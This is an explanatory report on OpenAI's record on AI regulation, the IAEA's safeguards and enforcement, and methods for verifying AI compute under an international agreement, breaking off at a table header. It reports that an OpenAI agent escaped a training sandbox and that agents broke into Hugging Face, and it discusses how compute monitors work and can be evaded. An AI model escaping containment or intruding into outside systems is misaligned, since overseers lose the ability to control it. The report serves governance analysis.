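OpenAI's early record in Europe was poor. On May 24, 2023, two days after the post on superintelligence, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might leave Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days. That June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft law. The company had argued that GPT-3, its leading language model, was not a high-risk system by itself. The European Parliament later approved a version that omitted earlier wording treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

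OpenAI could reply that this was consistent with its proposal, which exempted existing models from strict rules. Its 2024 opposition to California's SB 1047 is harder to explain. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and left small developers alone, much as the 2023 post had recommended. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, although Congress was not close to passing any. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

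By September 2026, OpenAI was listing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill among the frontier safety measures it had supported. This is a real improvement, but the company risked little with its latest endorsements. It announced its support for all four California bills after the legislature had passed them, when only the governor could still stop them.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leadership had funded the other side of the debate over AI regulation. In 2025, Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns for a single national AI policy rather than differing state rules. Its backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, committed more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that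 supports Donald Trump. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

These were personal donations, people support politicians for many reasons, and OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it. But Brockman is the company's president and signed both the 2023 proposal and the November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI law will pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to OpenAI's blog posts.

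### Racing and pausing

The case that OpenAI kept racing starts with its releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just before its chief scientist warned that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week before the Security Council meeting, after calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". A company could reasonably release a finished model while delaying the training of a stronger one, but a release brings in customers and revenue, which pay for the next model.

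In OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development*, Lehane explained the company's "flywheel", in which better models bring more users and revenue, which pay for the compute to build the next generation. According to Lehane, OpenAI's Stargate project had announced data center sites worth more than $400 billion over three years by October 2025, or about $11 billion a month. A pause would disappoint investors who had paid for growth, but it would not waste all of that money, because the data centers could still serve existing models.

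OpenAI's compliance with the rules it supports is also in doubt. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 14, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. This is a critic's accusation and not a legal finding, but if it is right, OpenAI failed to meet one of the easier requirements an international agency would impose, which is to publish a document about its own model.

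OpenAI did, however, halt parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the pause set the company back. Even so, the two pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI's talk of caution affects what it does, because a firm interested only in winning would have repaired the sandbox and kept training.

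At the Security Council, Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and said the company had slowed down "unilaterally" before and would again. About three weeks later, he reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. Both statements can be true if OpenAI is willing to pause for weeks to fix a particular problem but not to give up its position for good. An international agency would be for that lasting kind of restraint, which OpenAI has not shown it would accept on its own.

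### A safe thing to ask for

This record supports a cynical view of the proposal. An international agency needs at least the United States and China to agree, and they may never do so. A company can ask for one and gain a reputation for responsibility while expecting no new constraints. It can also cite the need for global rules whenever a state or national government proposes its own. On this view, people should give little weight to OpenAI's support for an agency and a lot to how it responded to laws that had a real chance of passing.

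By that test, OpenAI did badly from 2023 to 2025. It lobbied to soften the European law, opposed SB 1047 and, in the Senate, rejected prior approval. It did better in 2026, when it asked Congress for compulsory evaluations and audits. Those requests were riskier because several frontier safety bills were taking shape in Congress, and OpenAI might have got what it asked for.

OpenAI's proposals do not fit well with Gary Marcus's warning about regulatory capture, that burdensome rules would shut out small competitors. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and he defended open models, which anyone can download. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in the established companies. The Financial Times plan is more open to suspicion, because a forum that gives frontier AI to countries that follow its rules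 would also bring customers to the few companies that sell it.

Capture can also work by keeping rules weak. The industry has the experts, so it drafts the standards and chooses ones it can accept. This version fits OpenAI's conduct better. Curi wrote that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach to coordinating with China. The standards OpenAI offered that week ruled out licenses, its blueprint leaves release decisions to developers, and a federal law that overrides the states would block stricter rules where they have tended to start. None of this proves bad faith, since a company that sincerely believed in light rules would propose the same ones.

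Critics can consistently make both accusations only if they apply them to different rules, because OpenAI can't profit from capturing an agency that never exists. Perhaps the company asks for a strong global agency because it expects none to be created, while shaping the weak national rules that will take effect. The evidence fits that explanation fairly well up to 2025, but less well after Pachocki's essay and the pauses, which brought OpenAI bad publicity and lost time.

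### Restraint that depends on others

OpenAI's defenders have a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop alone. Stopping alone would also do little for safety, since a rival would build the dangerous model a little later. Similarly, someone might gladly pay a higher tax if everyone had to, but not send the government extra money voluntarily.

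Pachocki thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI, though he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument has some merit, because defenders can't protect a power grid with models weaker than the ones attacking it. But every leading laboratory can make the same argument about the others, so it gives none of them a reason to stop.

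Conditional restraint can also lower safety standards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework that governs its releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its conditions included first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly admitting that it was adjusting its rules. But if every laboratory had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's own policy is therefore a strong argument for an outside authority.

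A company whose restraint really depends on others should be eager to settle what everyone would agree to, and OpenAI has made some progress on this. In OpenAI's November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's capability relative to people's, which could loosen as safety methods improved. The 2023 cap had no unit of measurement. They now suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. According to Constantin, Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores the week before.

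Perplexity is easy to compute, but a limit based on it would miss some dangerous improvements. Developers improve models a great deal after the initial training, for example by teaching them to use tools or to work on a problem for hours, and this can make a model much more dangerous without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't. The lack of a checker matters most for a company in OpenAI's position, because OpenAI has made its own restraint depend on what its rivals do and would have no reliable way to find out what they are doing.

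## What does the International Atomic Energy Agency do, and what can it not do?

The IAEA helps governments find out what their rivals are doing with nuclear material. Its inspectors track uranium and plutonium in most of the world's countries, and if they cannot account for some of it, the agency tells its member states. The inspectors cannot fine anyone, close a reactor or enter a site by force. Governments settled for an agency with these limited powers after a much more ambitious plan failed.

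### The bargain behind the agency

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US government's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It had some reason for suspicion, since the plan would have stopped its work on a bomb while the Americans kept theirs and knew how to make more. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

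Baruch had started from a State Department study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report considered letting governments keep dangerous plants and sending inspectors to check on them. It argued that this would fail, because each government could still turn its plants to making weapons. The IAEA's inspectors now do more or less the job that the report considered inadequate.

President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their fissionable material, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb, to an international agency that would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, came into force in July 1957 and still provides for this bank of nuclear material. Members may deposit material, and the agency must spread its stores so that no country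 or region holds too much. States made little use of the bank because they could buy fuel directly from one another. The Statute also gives the agency work that mattered more, which is to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

In its early years, the IAEA had little to inspect. Safeguards covered only what the agency had supplied or what states had asked it to check, and its first inspection rules, in 1961, applied only to small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to help them develop it and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The legal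 obligation to let inspectors in comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each state without nuclear weapons signs with the IAEA.

The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested weapons before 1967, keep their weapons and does not require them to accept safeguards. All five have volunteered some of their civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect. The offers responded to worries among countries without weapons that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The five countries' agreements also allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspections only of particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190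 states in 2024*. The countries with nuclear weapons therefore face the lightest inspections, whereas Altman's agency would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI.

### How safeguards work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Inspectors therefore pay particular attention to enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can supply material for a bomb.

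A government first declares its stocks of nuclear material and the designs of its facilities to the agency, and updates both as they change. The full procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, not when it is mined. Until 1992, a government did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The agency's Board of Governors then asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, which gives inspectors years to plan how to monitor it.

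Inspectors then check the declaration as an auditor checks a warehouse. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports, measure some of the material themselves and calculate a balance for each period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error.

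The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. An unbroken seal is good evidence that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. Cameras record what enters and leaves rooms where material could be diverted.

Laboratories analyze samples of nuclear material to confirm that it is what the operator says. They also analyze dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces, because a few particles can reveal work that a government never reported. Inspectors found uranium traces at several undeclared sites in Iran, which led to the long investigation described in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

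The agency's safeguards work best at places the government has declared. To check the rest of the country, the agency relies heavily on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose standard text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear-related activity and let inspectors into more places, some of them at short notice. The agency needs this information and access to conclude that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can usually draw that conclusion only about the declared material. The NPT does not require states to accept the protocol.

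A gap in comprehensive agreements also lets a state remove nuclear material from safeguards to power naval vessels such as submarines, as long as it promises not to make weapons with the material and agrees on an arrangement with the agency.

### How much can go missing?

The agency measures its task in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). For uranium below 20%, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. A skilled designer could make a bomb with less, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out that people often wrongly call these the minimum amounts.

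In June 2025, for example, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could build as many as ten bombs from it.

Measurement error alone can make several bombs' worth of material appear to be missing from a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%. That uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each, so an apparent loss of that size would be unremarkable.

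If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A theft of 80 kg would then trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

Inspectors can calculate the balance more often. If they do it monthly, each balance covers about 667 kg, so the uncertainty is 6.7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity. This makes a large, sudden theft easier to detect, but it helps less against someone who takes a little each month. Small thefts are particularly hard to detect if the plant's instruments always err in the same direction, because the monthly errors then add up to 80 kg over the year. Better accounting cannot solve this by itself, so inspectors of large plants rely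 heavily on seals, cameras and the agency's own measuring equipment to detect plutonium leaving by an unauthorized route.

The Glossary says safeguards cannot provide absolute assurance that governments aren't cheating, so the agency aims for credible assurance and hopes the risk of early detection will deter them.

### Who enforces the rules?

An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries and decides most questions by a simple majority, with no vetoes. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the Statute requires the Board to report the violation to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, and to call on the state to remedy it.

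The agency has few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. A country with its own enrichment plants has much less to lose from these penalties than one that depends on the IAEA for fuel or equipment.

Serious punishment, such as sanctions, must come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. The NPT allows the same five countries to keep nuclear weapons. Baruch had tried to remove the veto from nuclear matters, and the Soviet refusal was one of the main reasons his plan failed. The IAEA's founders kept the veto, which made the agency acceptable to the great powers but also lets each of them block punishment of friendly countries.

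The original safeguards missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, doing some of the work at the same research center the inspectors visited. The inspectors had little means of looking for anything beyond the declared material. The outside world learned the scale of the program only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers as a condition of the ceasefire. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure.

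The inspectors did much better in North Korea. After they began work there in 1992, laboratory analysis suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported it to the Security Council a few weeks later. North Korea then suspended its departure and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, though other states dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Because the NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice, a government can use its membership to acquire civilian technology and leave once it is ready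 to build a bomb.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Iran is the hardest current case, because the agency has found a violation and lost track of nuclear material there. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and also stopped sending the agency early designs of new facilities. On June 12, 2025, the agency's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by not cooperating fully since 2019 over undeclared material and activities.

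Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September on how inspections could resume. Grossi told the Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The Board then adopted a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement over the same day. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

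By mid-November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Bushehr is among the least worrying sites in the country. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, according to the Associated Press (2026), *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not checked Iran's for almost a year and a half.

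The agency is therefore working from old records and satellite pictures. Its June 2026 report describes regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The pictures cannot show what the vehicles carried, or whether the uranium is still there. The agency also doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan to find an enrichment plant that Iran announced in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

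The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Eight countries abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues. In a joint statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the referral mandatory and praised the Board's patience in postponing it. The Statute sets no deadline for a referral, so the Board can use the threat of one as a bargaining tool.

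An earlier referral had much greater consequences. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended those measures under a 2015 nuclear deal and restored them in 2025. Russia and China, which had been willing to vote for sanctions in 2006, joined Iran in condemning the 2026 referral, which they said had no legal basis. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access at a Council meeting on October 27, but new sanctions seemed unlikely. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China hold vetoes.

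Iran denies that it broke the agreement. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help explain why inspectors lost access, but they cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came the day before the bombing began and concerned Iran's conduct over the previous six years.

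Iran has a better argument about the future. It told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The Statute forbids IAEA staff to disclose confidential information, but Iran could reasonably fear that its enemies would use an accurate inspection report to choose targets. The four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. That may be true, but it does not address Iran's fear of another attack, and one of the four governments had carried out some of the bombing.

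These cases make the agency look weaker than it probably is, because a government that gives up on a bomb because it fears inspectors attracts little attention. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. American security guarantees and export controls are much of the reason, but inspections probably helped, since a country is more willing to go without the bomb if it can check that its neighbors are doing the same.

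### Safeguards are binding, but safety standards mostly aren't

The agency has much less authority in its work on nuclear accidents. It publishes detailed safety standards on matters such as reactor design, waste storage and protecting workers from radiation. Under the Statute, these standards apply to the agency's own operations, to projects that use its materials or help, and to anything else for which a state requests them. A country that builds a reactor without the agency's help can ignore the standards unless it has agreed to follow them.

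The Statute treats safeguards almost the same way as safety standards, which the agency applies to its own projects or at a state's request. Safeguards became compulsory for most of the world because the NPT obliged states to sign agreements accepting them. No treaty has made the safety standards compulsory in this way. The closest is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Its members must follow general safety principles and submit reports on their power plants for other members to review, but it does not provide for international inspectors or penalties.

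The IAEA sends teams of experts to review the safety of reactors, but only when a government invites them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, Yukiya Amano, then the director general, suggested that such teams review reactors chosen at random. The member states kept the reviews voluntary rather than let an international body decide whether their reactors were safe.

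Many countries write the IAEA's standards into national law, so the standards affect how people build and run reactors. But national regulators enforce them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a reactor a license or order it to close, and the IAEA can do neither.

The agency has come closest to such a power in its own projects. A state that asks for its materials or equipment must let it examine the plant's design, follow the health and safety measures it prescribes and admit its inspectors. If the state breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the agency can take its materials back. Altman's July 2026 proposal for a forum that shares AI with those who follow its rules is somewhat similar. But the agency's conditions apply only to states that ask for its help, and few large nuclear programs depend on that help.

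The IAEA's binding power is therefore mainly to check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman reportedly favored an agency that would enforce safety standards on every developer of frontier AI. Governments have never given the IAEA a comparable power over nuclear safety.

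## What would inspectors of AI measure and test?

The best candidate for AI inspectors to measure is computing power, as IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium. With today's methods, inspectors could find and visit most large data centers. They could not yet reliably check what the chips inside were being used for, and no test they could run would prove that a model was safe.

### Why count compute?

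A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model. Data and algorithms are files that people can easily copy and hide, but training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). That many chips need large buildings, heavy cooling equipment and a large power supply.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. An agency could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories.

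Anyone who knows four numbers can work out how much compute a training run used:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time*

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, it is about 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that speed a run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

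Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 such chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP*

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws 140 megawatts (MW). Over 100 days it uses 336 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use in a year.

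This run would exceed all the main legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. The run would pass the EU threshold on its third day and the American one on its 29th. By the end, it would have used about 35 times the EU threshold and 3.5 times the American one.

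Inspectors could measure some of the four numbers better than others. They can count chips, and an electricity meter shows roughly how long the chips ran. Utilization is much harder to see from outside. An inspector could calculate from a bill for 336 gigawatt-hours that the chips ran for 240 million chip-hours and did at most 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the total if they ran at full speed. But the bill would look much the same if the company had trained five smaller models, or had spent the 100 days answering customers' questions. Governments avoid the problem by relying on companies' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the United States or the UK.

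### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has described its computing accurately, that the computing it described follows the rules, that known data centers are running no other large jobs, and that nobody is running a hidden data center. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the task inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only about as effective as that task.

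Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest are in China and many probably belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as the example run needs. A register that tracked every new chip from the factory would keep this number from growing but would not find chips already sold.

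Inspectors could easily check sales and shipping records, but these are easy to forge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study of American export controls, rates such paperwork as having low effectiveness and rates two newer ideas much higher. In the first, an inspector picks a chip at random and requires its owner to send it to a nearby embassy within a day or two, which is hard to do if the chip is secretly in another country. In the second, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. Nvidia is developing a version of this second method. A worldwide network of servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum for this industry. But the method works only after someone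 has installed the chip and connected it, and a capable government might be able to falsify the timing.

Satellites can find big data centers without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite pictures found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A data center of 1 MW uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one of 0.1 MW fits in a shipping container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines, aluminum smelters and paper mills draw steady power day and night, just as data centers do.

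With a detection limit of 10 MW, satellites might barely detect the smallest site able to cross the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Such a site would need about 8,000 H100s at 40% utilization and would draw 11 MW. Satellites would probably miss the smallest site able to cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time, which would need about 800 chips and draw 1.1 MW. The 10 MW limit comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out even a secret site with 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one would be difficult.

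Visiting data centers is the most dependable way to check chips that inspectors already know about. Inspectors count the machines and compare serial numbers with the records, but they also need to confirm that the machines work. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Cameras can monitor the sites between visits, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing fake video feed.

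### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data center would see rows of nearly identical machines. The same chips can train a harmless model, train a dangerous one, or simulate the climate, so inspectors could not learn the most important fact, how the chips are being used, by counting them.

Shavit (2023) proposed an early and influential inspection method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. Each chip would periodically save a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the developer's record, and repeat parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

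Inspectors can check a sample of chips because a large training run uses many chips, and finding one of them is enough to detect the run. Shavit calculated that 232,000 chip checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of checks needed rises in proportion to the number of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the run. With twice as many chips of that speed, the agency would need about 460 inspectors to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, or 46 to catch runs of 10^26.

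An agency could afford that many people, but the technology they would rely on is unfinished. Nobody has built fingerprinting that could withstand tampering by a government, or proven a way to detect a forged training record. Three years after Shavit's paper, Ansari still rated this kind of proof as needing research and development.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check on a running chip. One is to have the chip's own security features log its work. This would give the clearest view, and some AI chips already have early versions of these features. But current versions are probably hackable, and inspectors would have to trust whoever designed the chip. Another way is to attach devices that record the data passing between chips, though the strongest version would require chipmakers to redesign hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*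 (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, still only a design, that records only what passes between a data center and the outside world.

The third way is to attach sensors that measure physical signals, such as the electric current a chip draws, and it has produced the most encouraging recent experiments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five seconds of this data, their program distinguished between training, running a finished model and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power use dips regularly, when it stops to update the model's weights, the numbers that store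 what the model has learned. The program was less reliable when the researchers disguised the training, but an additional test for the dips recovered most of the loss.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that was trained only on permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

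Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a data center. If each of 100,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of chips at once, but someone has to show that this works on a real cluster. Kimpson also found that the monitor can miss hidden training without any warning if the original recordings of permitted work are unsound. Inspectors would have to supervise those recordings closely.

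Even a perfect sensor of this kind would show only that a chip was training something. Inspectors would need the developer's records to learn what it was training, and a way to confirm those records without exposing trade secrets. It is far easier to verify that a data center is switched off, so a complete halt would be easier to police inside a known data center than a rule that permits some training and forbids the rest. Barnett suggests switching data centers off as a last resort if governments stop trusting the other checks, though this would also stop any useful work the chips could have been doing.

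### Asking the people who work there

Baker and colleagues also rely on the large number of people needed to build frontier AI. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. An agency could let employees report violations anonymously, reward them for doing so, and hold regular private meetings with staff so that a company could not easily keep them away from inspectors. It could also interview employees who had not come forward. National intelligence agencies could share what they learn, as they have often done with the IAEA.

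If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A careful violator would choose the 20 most loyal people, making the real chance even lower. Reporting by staff therefore works best against violations that need many workers, and it will become less useful as AI takes over more of the work.

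The table compares these checks, along with tests of the models themselves.

| Check | What it can show | Access it needs | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Who bought chips and where they should be | Company and customs records | Trade records usable now; a full register could follow fairly soon |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a working chip is | Software on each chip and a network of trusted servers | Early prototype |
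| Satellite pictures and power data | Large data centers, above about 10 MW | None for satellites; help from utilities for power records | Usable now |
| Visits to data centers | How many chips are there and whether they match the records | Entry to the building | Usable now, but slow and costly |
| Current sensors | Whether chips are training a model | A device attached to the machines | Experiments on single chips |
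| Network recorders | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Devices on the network, possibly redesigned hardware | Designs |
| Chip logs and training records | How a developer trained a particular model | Secure chips and confidential records | Years of research and development |
| Protected reporting by staff | Any violation that employees know about | Private contact with employees | Usable now; reliability unknown |
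| Model tests | Some dangerous abilities and behavior | The model itself, preferably before release | In use, with serious gaps |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. One estimate in the paper is that secure monitoring features for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Work begun at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If early superintelligence is only a couple of years away, as Altman thinks it might be, an agency would have to start with site visits, records, interviews and model tests, and could not independently confirm most of what companies told it about their computing.

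### How a threshold wears out

Gains in efficiency would make a fixed threshold less effective over time, just as they would loosen a yearly cap on compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a common estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the example run would shrink as follows if the company still took 100 days and used the same type of chip.

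| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Chips | Power |
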